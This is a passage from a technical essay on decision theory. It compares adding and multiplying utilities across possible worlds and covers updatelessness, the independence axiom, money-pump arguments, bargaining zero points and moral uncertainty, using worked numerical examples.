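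Paying Omega does not violate independence either. Independence concerns gambles that share the same alternative, and here the heads world yields $10,000 under the policy of paying and nothing under the policy of refusing. The agent can therefore prefer keeping $100 when nothing else is at stake, but prefer the policy of paying when there is also a heads world to consider. Alice and Bob's two plans, by contrast, do share the same alternative, California. So an agent can be updateless without violating independence, and an updateless agent that violates it needs a reason other than updatelessness.

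### Does every argument for expected utility assume updating?

In a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, Garrabrant called expected utility maximization a mistake. Every argument for it that he knew of assumes that when you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds in which you would have observed something else. But a reflectively stable agent, one that wouldn't want to change how it makes decisions, still cares about those worlds. Garrabrant thought that the discovery of updatelessness should have led people to abandon utility theory, and wrote, "I think we failed to notice." In the discussion that followed, he said he was confident only of a narrower claim, that anyone convinced by the usual style of argument for independence should also be convinced to update, and so to be reflectively unstable.

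The narrower claim is right about money pumps and Hammond's theorem, since consequentialism is the requirement to ignore whatever is no longer possible. But independence has other defences. For example, the argument that only one world is actual doesn't require anyone to stop caring about the others, and a linear updateless agent can accept it and still pay Omega.

Fallenstein's argument is a harder case because its perfect reasoner chooses a single lookup table covering every situation and never revises it, which is not how an agent that forgets other worlds would behave. However, the argument for independence depends on judging how a plan would look after each possible piece of news, and Garrabrant could object that this already sets the other worlds aside. Ihor objects instead that the reasoner stands outside time, while real agents live through events and should evaluate their whole trajectory.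 But, as one reader replied, Fallenstein's reasoner does evaluate whole trajectories.

Nesov gave a more radical reason for doubt in reply to Garrabrant. The argument is that coherence is a relation between several decisions, and an agent that chooses a single policy for everything makes only one. Asking which of two lotteries it prefers means asking what it would do if someone banned most of its policies just before it chose, which isn't going to happen.

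If Nesov is right, the product loses as much support as the sum. A single choice of policy can usually be explained by either rule with suitable weights. Nash derived the product partly from the condition that removing options nobody would choose makes no difference, which relates choices from different menus. An agent that doesn't have to be coherent across menus doesn't have to meet that condition. Nesov still thought that coherence belongs in any decision theory, and that expected utility is no more of a mistake than updatelessness, which has no account of coherence. Coherence across menus is also useful in practice, because the designer of an updateless agent has to specify its rule before knowing which policies will be available.

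Dai's doubts about independence predate updateless decision theory. In the vaccine example from *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, you and your copy each have three buttons. The first gives whoever presses it vaccine A, the second gives vaccine B, and the third gives A to the original and B to the copy. You press the third so that one of you gets each vaccine. Dai pointed out that "I get vaccine A" has no utility of its own. The outcome "we both get vaccine A" does have a utility, but if you use outcomes like that, the probability that you are the original no longer affects the decision.

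In a 2026 comment on Ihor's essay, Dai said that updateless decision theory came partly from asking what happens without independence. The first write-up still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, as a "temporary placeholder". Dai knew of nothing that had replaced it.

The vaccine example shows a limit on where independence applies, but it doesn't give a reason to multiply utilities. Suppose exactly one vaccine works, and there is a 0.6 probability that it is A. The three buttons then succeed with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 1. An agent that maximizes the chance of success presses the third, and its preferences between complete outcomes satisfy every VNM axiom.

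### Acting against one's present preferences

Gustafsson (2022) argues against resolute choice in a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments*. In the comments on Ihor's essay, Thornley summarized the argument as a dilemma. A resolute agent may act against its own preferences at the moment of choice, which seems irrational. Or it may change its preferences to suit the plan, but then resolute choice does not defend the preferences it had before.

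Alice and Bob face the dilemma once the trader's offer has failed and they are about to move to Atlanta. If they still prefer Boston, their preference doesn't explain why they are going to Atlanta. If they now prefer Atlanta, they have avoided exploitation by giving up the preference that was supposed to be safe.

Ihor answered that an agent's preferences can be about the whole trajectory from the beginning, in which case they never change and the agent never acts against them. The couple can likewise say that they preferred the policy ending in Atlanta before they heard about the job offer, and still do. When they said they preferred Boston to Atlanta, they meant only that they would choose Boston if there had never been a job. This is consistent, but to tell which city they want, one has to know what might have happened as well as what the cities are like and how the couple feels about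 them.

Another of Ihor's readers thought it strange to worry about money pumps and then abandon consequentialism. Money pumps are bad because they leave you with less than you could have had, and so does choosing an option you like less. This reader and the couple disagree about which numbers to compare. To the reader, the couple are giving up 0.24 for 0.16, but the couple would say the relevant numbers are 0.336 and 0.288.

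The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* similarly says that Gustafsson's case against resoluteness relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that one should treat the rest of a decision tree as if it were the whole tree. This is essentially Hammond's consequentialism, which anyone who would pay Omega has already rejected, but someone who would refuse Omega has no such reason to dismiss the dilemma. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because the rationality of an action is a local matter. On that view, the couple can avoid being exploited by the trader, but rationality doesn't require them to go to Atlanta.

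Updateless agents face the dilemma whether they add utilities or multiply them, so it doesn't favour adding. A linear updateless agent that hands Omega $100 on tails gets nothing in return in the only world that is still possible. If it answers that it has always preferred the policy of paying, Alice and Bob can give the same answer.

Thornley also questioned Ihor's argument that independence must be too strong because so many research programmes have relaxed it. He said that two of the theories Ihor listed, Quiggin's rank-dependent theory and Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, describe how people choose, not how they ought to. But he noted that Lara Buchak defends a rank-dependent theory as a standard of rationality.

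### Choices that leave both parts worse off

Gustafsson (2021) raises a problem that can arise without a trader in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*. Prioritarianism is the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Its ex ante version applies a function with diminishing returns to each person's expected well-being and adds up the results. If the function is the logarithm, the total is the logarithm of the product of their expectations. So an equally weighted product of expected utilities is one form of ex ante prioritarianism, if all the expectations are positive.

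Gustafsson's example reuses the payoffs from the earlier comparison of the product with the rules that multiply first. The agent chooses after a fair coin lands. On heads, the agent can give Alice and Bob 0.5 each, or give Alice 1 and Bob 0.1. On tails, it can give them 0.5 each, or give Alice 0.1 and Bob 1.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal on heads and tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
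| Unequal on heads only | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.225 |
| Unequal on tails only | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| Unequal on heads and tails | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.3025 |

An agent that multiplies again after the coin lands compares 0.25 with 0.1 and chooses equality either way. Alice and Bob therefore each expect 0.5, although another plan would have given each of them 0.55. Gustafsson shows that the same thing happens with any strictly concave function. The main advantage of multiplying expected utilities over multiplying within outcomes was that it respects ex ante Pareto, but this series of choices follows that rule and violates ex ante Pareto.

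The result doesn't apply to an agent that never re-decides, because such an agent chooses the plan in the last row and sticks to it. Gustafsson accepts that a resolute version of the view avoids the problem if the agent evaluates plans from the start of the tree, but he raises two objections to this version.

One difficulty is that the starting point is arbitrary, since we could have drawn a tree that began earlier. If every agent starts from its own first choice, the problem comes back when one agent decides on heads and another on tails. If everyone starts from the beginning of time, some people's expectations are unclear because those people might never have existed. Using possible worlds avoids the difficulty about existence, since a theorist can assign each world a value for every policy, and the prior again serves as the starting point.

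But the case of the two agents is still a problem. Suppose engineers build the agent only after the coin has landed, and include the result in its prior. It will choose equality whether the coin landed heads or tails, so Alice and Bob again expect 0.5 each. Never re-deciding therefore protects the parts only from uncertainty that the prior still contains. An agent that adds utilities with equal weights chooses the unequal payoffs in both cases, because they total 1.1 rather than 1, so Alice and Bob expect 0.55 each whenever the agent is built, even if it re-decides.

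Gustafsson also objects that a resolute agent abandons the idea behind prioritarianism. If the coin lands heads, the agent knowingly gives Alice 1 and Bob 0.1, when it could have given them 0.5 each. Gustafsson thinks that what might have happened on tails no longer matters by then. Someone who multiplies utilities to help whoever is worst off has no good answer to this objection, but someone who multiplies them to give people fair chances can accept the result, because Bob had the same chance as Alice.

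### A cost that remains with a single choice

Now suppose the alternative to the coin toss gives each part 0.4, and the agent must make a final choice before the toss.

| Option | Product of expected utilities |
| --- | --- |
| (1, 0.1) for certain | 0.1 |
| (0.1, 1) for certain | 0.1 |
| (0.4, 0.4) for certain | 0.16 |
| A fair coin toss between (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) | 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 |

As in the earlier comparison with (0.5, 0.5), the agent prefers the toss to the equal payoffs, although it ranks both possible results of the toss below them. This violates dominance, the principle that an option is better if its result is better however chance turns out. Fleurbaey and colleagues call dominance the minimal requirement of social rationality. They think violating it is a more serious problem for rules based on expected utilities than inconsistency over time. They credit Epstein and Segal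 with a solution to the latter.

Updatelessness can't help here, because the agent makes only one decision and has no chance to abandon it. The agent will also pay for the toss. If the toss costs the winning part 0.1, each part's expected utility is 0.45, and the product is 0.2025, still above 0.16. After paying, the agent is certain to end up with (0.9, 0) or (0, 0.9). As a sure outcome, either would have a product of 0, the lowest possible score.

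Its defenders can point out that both parts want the toss, even at that price, since 0.45 is more than 0.4. Any rule that satisfies ex ante Pareto must agree with them. If something has gone wrong, it is the judgement that (0.4, 0.4) is better than both unequal outcomes. No weighted sum makes that judgement. With positive weights a and b, it would require

0.4(a + b) > a + 0.1b and 0.4(a + b) > 0.1a + b,

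and adding the two inequalities gives 0.8(a + b) > 1.1(a + b), which is impossible. So anyone who prefers (0.4, 0.4) to both unequal outcomes has to give up either dominance or, like the expected geometric mean, Pareto.

Fleurbaey and colleagues try to avoid the problem by letting the value of a result depend on what else might have happened. Then (1, 0.1) after a fair toss can be better than (1, 0.1) handed out directly, and dominance no longer forbids the toss. An updateless agent may find this natural, since it never evaluates a result apart from the policy that led to it. But this approach again rewrites the outcomes, and it needs a reason to care about the toss that didn't happen. Among people, Fleurbaey and colleagues find that we still have to choose between giving priority to the worst off and respecting people's own preferences about risk if we also want to evaluate a choice that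 affects only some people without considering everyone else.

### Safety without multiplication

Keeping to a policy protects agents from exploitation under many rules besides the product. Suppose Alice and Bob rank plans by the expected utility of whichever of them does worse. They prefer Boston to Atlanta, 0.3 to 0.2, but prefer Atlanta to Boston as the fallback from California, 0.40 to 0.30. These are the same choices as before, and if Alice and Bob are updateless, they refuse the same trades. The trader's failure to exploit them is therefore no evidence that they should multiply their utilities.

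Resoluteness can protect even an agent whose preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A trader would normally lead such an agent from A to C to B and back to A, charging a fee for at least one of the trades. The agent can avoid this by refusing to complete the circle. But it still has no best plan to commit to, because it always prefers some other option to the one it settles on. Remembering other possible worlds doesn't help, since the agent learns nothing during the trades that it could update on. Updatelessness therefore explains why Alice and Bob can do without independence and still keep transitivity, as Garrabrant wants.

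Updatelessness defeats the money-pump argument for independence, but it doesn't determine what should replace independence. Garrabrant suggested that an updateless agent could start with any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries and choose the policy whose lottery ranks highest. Such an agent can therefore add its parts' utilities, multiply them, or consider only the worst-off part. A reason to multiply must come from elsewhere, such as fairness between the parts or the lack of a common unit for their utilities.

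## Zero points, scales and the division into worlds

A product of utilities doesn't need a common unit, but it does need a zero for each part, and VNM utilities supply neither. Suppose two worlds are equally likely and the agent is choosing between the policies (6, 3) and (4, 4). Every row of this table describes the same preferences within each world:

| Change to the utilities | First policy | Second policy | Sums | Products |
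| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (6, 3) | (4, 4) | 9 and 8 | 18 and 16 |
| Triple world 2's utilities | (6, 9) | (4, 12) | 15 and 16 | 54 and 48 |
| Add 4 to world 1's utilities | (10, 3) | (8, 4) | 13 and 12 | 30 and 32 |

Tripling world 2's utilities triples every product, so the first policy still has the larger product, but now the second has the larger sum. Adding 4 to world 1's utilities adds 4 to every sum, so the first policy still has the larger sum, but now the second has the larger product.

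*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) calls these properties zero independence and scale independence, and says that zero independence essentially singles out the sum. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, Moulin (2002) derives a family of rules from three weaker conditions. A part that does equally well under both options must not affect the choice, changing every part's unit by the same factor must not change the choice, and narrowing the gap between two parts without changing their total must never make things worse. The family runs from the sum, through the product, towards strict priority for the worst-off. The product is the only member whose choices also stay the same when each part's unit changes separately.

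If each part's zero is its utility from some reference policy, the option with the largest product of gains over that policy stays the same under both changes in the table. Adding a constant to a part's utilities raises its zero by the same amount, leaving its gains unchanged. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) proves scale independence for a rule that puts each part's zero at its average utility over all the options. Multiplying a part's utilities by c also multiplies its average by c, and therefore all its gains, so the same option has the largest product. The agent still has to choose the reference point.

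*Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* points out that a plain sum isn't well defined for VNM utilities and describes the usual remedy, which is to rescale utilities from 0 to 1, as Peitler and Schlag's rule also does. Rescaling requires two reference points for each part, a best and a worst, while the product of gains requires one.

### Doing without a common unit

In Demski's second puppies problem, the linear agent would switch from rainbows to puppies if a universe of puppies were worth 110 instead of 90. If nothing in the world determines which number is right, the linear agent's decision depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. The same policy maximizes the product of gains whichever number we use.

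*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) makes a similar point about games. The price of anarchy measures how far selfish play falls short of the best possible result. In the paper's example, rescaling one player's utilities changes the price of anarchy if welfare is the sum of the players' utilities, but not if it is their product.

Using a prior is also simpler when the units don't matter. Each weight in Harsanyi's sum combines a probability with a scale, so one has to compare units before turning a prior into weights. In a product, the prior probabilities can serve as exponents whatever the units are.

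But where units can be compared, the product throws information away. Suppose an agent must divide 100 crates of medicine between preparations for two equally likely epidemics, only one of which will happen. Each crate saves one person in the first epidemic and 1,000 people in the second. If the zero is nobody saved, and x crates go to the first epidemic, the product is

x × 1,000(100 − x),

which is largest at x = 50. The even split saves 25,025 people on average, while sending everything to the second epidemic saves 50,000. The factor of 1,000 makes no difference to the geometric agent's choice.

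That can be an advantage when the large number is suspect. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but has read that there are about 10¹⁹ of them. If she maximizes expected value, she may have to devote her life to a project she thinks is almost certainly worthless. Under a product, multiplying the stakes of a hypothesis doesn't by itself give it more influence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the bargaining approach somewhat more resistant to such fanaticism, though they aren't sure that fanaticism is a mistake. The resistance also depends on where the zero is.

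### Where to put the zero

The worst outcome is an obvious candidate for the zero point, because no policy can then count as a loss. Moulin notes that in most of his examples zero is the lowest level anyone can reach. Kaneko and Nakamura, who defined the product as a measure of social welfare in 1979, chose a more extreme zero: according to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), it is one of the worst states imaginable for everyone, such as the death of every member of society.

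If the zero is the worst option on the menu, adding a terrible option can change the choice among the others. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Abdullah, who awards grants and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The two theories value his applications as follows:

| Application | All animals | Humans only |
| --- | --- | --- |
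| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah gives the theories equal credence. If the rat experiment is not an option, the zeros are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease has the highest product, 5 × 9 = 45. Adding the experiment lowers the first zero to −50. Cash then has the highest product, 60 × 10 = 600, compared with 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease, even though nobody would seriously consider funding the experiment. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting each zero at the worst Pareto-optimal option, which keeps the experiment from affecting the choice.

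The rat experiment works against the theory that condemns it most strongly. Lowering a part's zero increases its gain over that zero under every policy, so any given improvement is proportionally smaller. When every zero is very far below the available policies, the product ranks them almost exactly as a weighted sum does, with part i's weight equal to its exponent divided by the distance to its zero. For example, with zeros at 0, the product ranks (4, 4) above (10, 0), by 16 to 0. If both zeros are 10 lower, it ranks (10, 0) first, by 20 × 10 = 200 to 14 × 14 = 196. A designer who uses an imaginary catastrophe as the zero therefore has to decide how bad the catastrophe would be in each world, which amounts to comparing units across worlds.

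The zeros can even outweigh the prior. Suppose there are two policies, a₁ and a₂, that part 1 prefers a₁ and part 2 prefers a₂, and that the agent can randomize between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the agent simply chooses a₂ if

p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − d₁)] × [(u₂(a₂) − d₂) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))],

where p₁ and p₂ are the parts' probabilities and d₁ and d₂ are their zeros. Let each part get 1 from its favourite policy and 0 from the other, and let d₁ be −1,000 and d₂ be −1. The right-hand side is then 1/1,000 × 2 = 0.002. If part 2 has a probability of only 1%, the left-hand side is about 0.01, so part 2 gets its way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are unsure whether realistic cases of fanaticism meet the condition.

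Demski sets the zero at what an updating agent would achieve. This protects each hypothesis but leaves open what kind of updating agent to imagine. Demski mentions one that maximizes expected utility after updating and one that uses Thompson sampling with the updated probabilities, and these can give different zeros. In the earlier two-box problem, the prior gives the left-hand box a 90% chance of holding the prize, and the agent observes nothing. The maximizing agent always opens the left-hand box, which gives utilities of (1, 0) in the two worlds, while Thompson sampling gives (0.9, 0.1). Every policy lies on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no bargain can improve on either zero in one world without lowering utility in the other. The agent therefore keeps whichever default its designer gave it, and wins the prize with probability 0.9 if it maximizes or 0.82 if it uses Thompson sampling.

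When people bargain, the natural zero is the disagreement point, which is what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that moral theories have a natural one, because theories bargain only metaphorically. They suggest choosing whichever disagreement point makes the resulting theory work best. Besides the worst outcome, they consider doing nothing and a "random dictator", which carries out each theory's favourite option with probability equal to one's credence in that theory. In the two-box problem, the random dictator is Thompson sampling again.

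Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, faces the same difficulty with agents in distant parts of a large universe, who might compromise between their goals without ever communicating. The default could be that each agent pursues its own goals, or it could be the threat point, where each chooses its fallback to improve its bargaining position. Bargaining from the threat point can leave an agent worse off than if everyone had pursued their own goals. Treutlein thinks coercion shouldn't matter when nobody can make an explicit threat, which is a reason not to use threat points for possible worlds either. But if the default is that each agent pursues its own goals, two agents can sometimes cooperate in a way that harms a third, and then there may be no compromise that improves on the default for everyone and that no subgroup would do better to leave.

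Treutlein still prefers a bargaining solution to adding up rescaled utilities, because a rescaled sum can leave an agent worse off than it would be without a compromise. A linear agent can avoid this by considering only policies that are at least as good as the default for every part, as Peitler's bargaining rule does, but then it also needs a default.

### Parts that cannot gain

Suppose an agent's prior includes a world where a meteor destroys the agent before it can act. Every policy gives this world the same utility. If the agent sums utilities across worlds, this world adds the same constant to every policy's total and leaves their ranking unchanged. If the agent instead multiplies gains over a reference point, and that point is the result of one of its policies, the gain in this world is always zero, so every product is zero. The agent becomes indifferent between all its policies because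 of a world it can't affect. Moulin's condition on parts (here, worlds) that do equally well either way forbids this, and the product satisfies that condition only when all utilities are positive.

Raising the gain to the power of the world's probability doesn't remove the veto, because zero to the power of a millionth is still zero. But a gain of one millionth, raised to the power of a millionth, is about 0.99999. An improbable world therefore has a veto if its gain is exactly zero, but almost no influence if its gain is slightly higher. If the zero point is the world's worst outcome, an agent that can randomize can usually remove the veto by giving a tiny probability to the policy that is best for that world. This fails when the world's utility is the same under every policy, as in the meteor case. It also fails when the zero point is a default that already maximizes the world's utility,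 as the updating agent's policy does for the Lizard World hypothesis.

Demski raises a harder case, in which one hypothesis is the exact negative of another. In the earlier bargain between rainbows and puppies, the two hypotheses gained about 27.8 and 25 over their defaults, for a product of about 694. The agent might also have one hypothesis on which more butterflies are better and another on which fewer are better, to exactly the same degree. Any change in the number of butterflies is a loss for one of them, so no permitted policy changes it. Both butterfly hypotheses therefore gain nothing, which reduces the product for the earlier bargain to 0 and leaves the agent indifferent between that bargain and the default. A reader asked whether one conflicting pair spoils the whole thing, and Demski agreed that it does.

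Hypotheses that are only nearly opposed are also a problem. They may share a small interest, and a policy that serves it gives both a tiny gain. Since units don't matter, doubling either gain doubles the product, just as doubling the puppy hypothesis's gain does.

One could repair the rule for the meteor and the butterflies by leaving out every part that no permitted policy can help. The repair fails if every hypothesis has an opposite, because every change from the default is then worse according to some hypothesis, which leaves nothing to bargain about. Demski expects such opposites to be common with machine learning, because the set of hypotheses is so broad. Demski tentatively suggests a "winning coalition", a set of hypotheses chosen so that it very probably includes what humans value. The policy would then have to be Pareto-optimal only for the coalition. This would make bargaining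 possible again, but hypotheses outside the coalition would no longer be protected, and the product doesn't determine which hypotheses belong in it.

A linear agent has less trouble with opposite hypotheses. If the two butterfly hypotheses are equally likely and use the same unit, they cancel, and the agent's choices depend on the other hypotheses. If one is more likely, the agent follows it with a weight equal to the difference in probability. The agent becomes indifferent to everything only if every hypothesis has an equally weighted opposite.

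The result we expect from opposed theories also depends on the available options. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant imagine that Jane is torn between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, which favours a contraception charity. If she splits her money evenly, the two gifts cancel out. But giving it to the Against Malaria Foundation has some value under both theories. If doing nothing is the zero point, that gift is a gain under both, so the product favours it.

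Vetoes exist because the rule excludes losses, which it must do because two losses multiply to a positive number. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example of Jenny, the compromise is worth 9 under both of her moral theories and the worst plan is worth −9 under both. If the zero is the random dictator point, which is (0, 0) here, both plans have a product of 81. If the worst plan were worth −10 under both theories, its product would be 100, and without the exclusion it would beat the compromise.

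### How many worlds?

A group of people has a definite number of members, but there is no obvious number of possible worlds. A world where a coin lands heads can count as one world, or as two worlds that differ in whether it rains. The geometric rules take an arithmetic mean inside each part and a geometric mean between parts, so their answer depends on the count. Suppose a policy pays 1, 4, 9 and 16 in four equally likely worlds:

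| Groups | Arithmetic mean of each group | Geometric mean of the groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four separate worlds | 1, 4, 9, 16 | 4.90 |
| {1, 4} and {9, 16} | 2.5, 12.5 | 5.59 |
| {1, 16} and {4, 9} | 8.5, 6.5 | 7.43 |
| All four together | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Suppose the agent is also offered a policy that pays 6 in every world, which scores 6 under any grouping. The agent accepts it under the first two groupings and refuses it under the last two, although the payoffs and probabilities are the same throughout. Merging groups never lowers a policy's score, and raises it most when the merged groups have very different payoffs.

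Using prior probabilities as exponents solves part of the problem. Without exponents, the product ranks a policy with utilities (6, 3) in worlds 1 and 2 above one with (4, 4), by 18 to 16. If we split world 2 into two identical copies, the utilities become (6, 3, 3) and (4, 4, 4), and the second policy ranks higher, by 64 to 54. With exponents, the split doesn't change the ranking, because the copies' probabilities add up to the original's. An agent can therefore ignore whether it rains, as long as rain never affects how well any policy does.

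Exponents don't help if the two halves have different payoffs. A group containing payoffs of 1 and 16 has a mean of 8.5, but treating them as separate parts gives a geometric mean of 4. Demski therefore says only that exponents make the rule "less dependent" on how one divides up the prior. The remaining dependence can determine a decision, such as whether Geometric UDT pays Omega.

Using the same mean at both levels would remove the dependence on grouping. Arithmetic means throughout give 7.5 for any grouping, and geometric means throughout give 4.90. But an agent that uses geometric means throughout is a Kelly bettor and no longer follows the rules that Garrabrant and Demski proposed.

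### Deciding together or one at a time

How decisions are divided up raises a similar problem, because Jenny finds her compromise only if she bargains over both choices together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give this problem as one of two main reasons to prefer maximizing expected value.

The difference arises because rescaling a theory's utilities doesn't change which option maximizes the product. For utilitarianism, 19 units depend on the donation and only 1 on whether Jenny kills. For commonsense morality, it is the reverse. In a separate bargain over the donation, rescaling can make the two theories' stakes equal, so neither has a stronger claim. In a joint bargain, both of a theory's stakes are measured in the same units, so Jenny can see which choice matters more under each theory. The rule can therefore take those differences into account without comparing stakes across theories, but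 only when the choices are bargained over together.

Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that an agent facing a series of choices should, in each one, give priority to the theories for which that choice has higher stakes than the agent's other choices. Jenny would then reach the compromise even if she decided one thing at a time, though she would still need some idea of what else she will have to decide. An updateless agent in principle bargains over all its choices together, which settles how to group its decisions but leaves open how to group its worlds.

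### Where to average and where to multiply

Garrabrant's 2022 essay *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* uses the term "AM-GM boundary" for the line between the arithmetic and geometric means. His main example is an agent that acts once a day and has several hypotheses about how its environment will respond. One hypothesis is almost right, but wrongly predicts that a certain action will get the agent eaten by wolves. If the agent gives this hypothesis enough probability and maximizes its expected reward each day, it never tries the action and so never discovers the mistake.

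Occasional random experiments help, but an agent that gradually stops experimenting can still go wrong. If a hypothesis predicts wolves only on days that are powers of two, there is some chance that the agent will never refute it and will keep acting on it on some of those days forever. With Thompson sampling, the agent's chance of acting correctly approaches 1. The agent uses an arithmetic mean within each hypothesis to find the action with the highest expected reward, and a geometric mean between hypotheses.

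Garrabrant describes a group inside the boundary as a single person whose parts may exploit each other. If the groups are too large, the agent falls for the wolves, or gives everything to whoever would gain the most from it. If they are too small, it may choose actions in proportion to their utilities and never really maximize anything. He says the right boundary depends on context, and he endorses exploitation between his own subagents in some places but not others. He raises the same question about his family, his country, his species and his branch of the quantum multiverse. One suggestion is to keep the groups small while still exploring and learning, and perhaps enlarge them later.

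The argument about wolves doesn't carry over easily to a single choice of policy. Garrabrant's agents care only about the next reward, an assumption he makes mostly for simplicity. An agent that maximized its total reward over many days would have its own reason to test the action, because the information would be useful later. In the model, an agent that is eaten also loses only one day's reward. If being eaten could end the experiment, Thompson sampling would sometimes choose an action that got the agent eaten.

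Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how the boundary can fail to match the intuition behind it. James is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more and wants to divide his donation between them. Dividing it can maximize the product even if each theory values every extra dollar equally. But the rule averages arithmetically over the chances of a coin toss, because they fall inside each theory. The product is therefore the same if James lets a suitably weighted coin decide which cause gets all the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss the coin.

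### Can a principle choose the groups?

Two groupings require no judgement about which worlds belong together. One puts every world into a single group, so the agent adds utilities across worlds. The other puts each fully described world in a separate group, so the agent maximizes the expected logarithm of its payoff, as long as it doesn't randomize. Any grouping in between needs a reason for where it divides the worlds, and a designer who may divide them anywhere has considerable freedom to choose the result.

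The best candidate I can find in this literature is to put two worlds in the same group exactly when the agent can compare their utilities. This follows from the argument about units, though none of these authors states it as a general rule.

An agent that values a dollar equally everywhere then has only one group, so it adds utilities and sends the medicine to the deadlier epidemic. The rainbow and puppy hypotheses form two groups, and the agent takes the arithmetic average over chance outcomes within each.

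This works well when the groups differ only in their values. Suppose a policy has a value of 16 in one world and 1 in another, the worlds are equally likely, and two moral theories both use those odds. If the theories are nearly identical, the policy's expected value is about 8.5 under each, and the geometric mean of the two expected values is also about 8.5. Counting the theories as one group instead of two would therefore change almost nothing.

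Demski's hypotheses also differ about the facts, because each is evaluated as if it were true. Suppose a policy pays 16 if the first hypothesis is true and 1 if the second is. If both have the same utility function, the principle puts them in one group, and the policy is worth 8.5. If the second utility function differs even slightly, in a way that makes the units incomparable, there are two groups, and the value drops to about 4. One could avoid this jump by using each hypothesis about values to evaluate the policy across all the worlds in the prior, as with Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's theories. But each hypothesis's utility would then depend on worlds in which that hypothesis is false, so all of them would be nosy neighbors.
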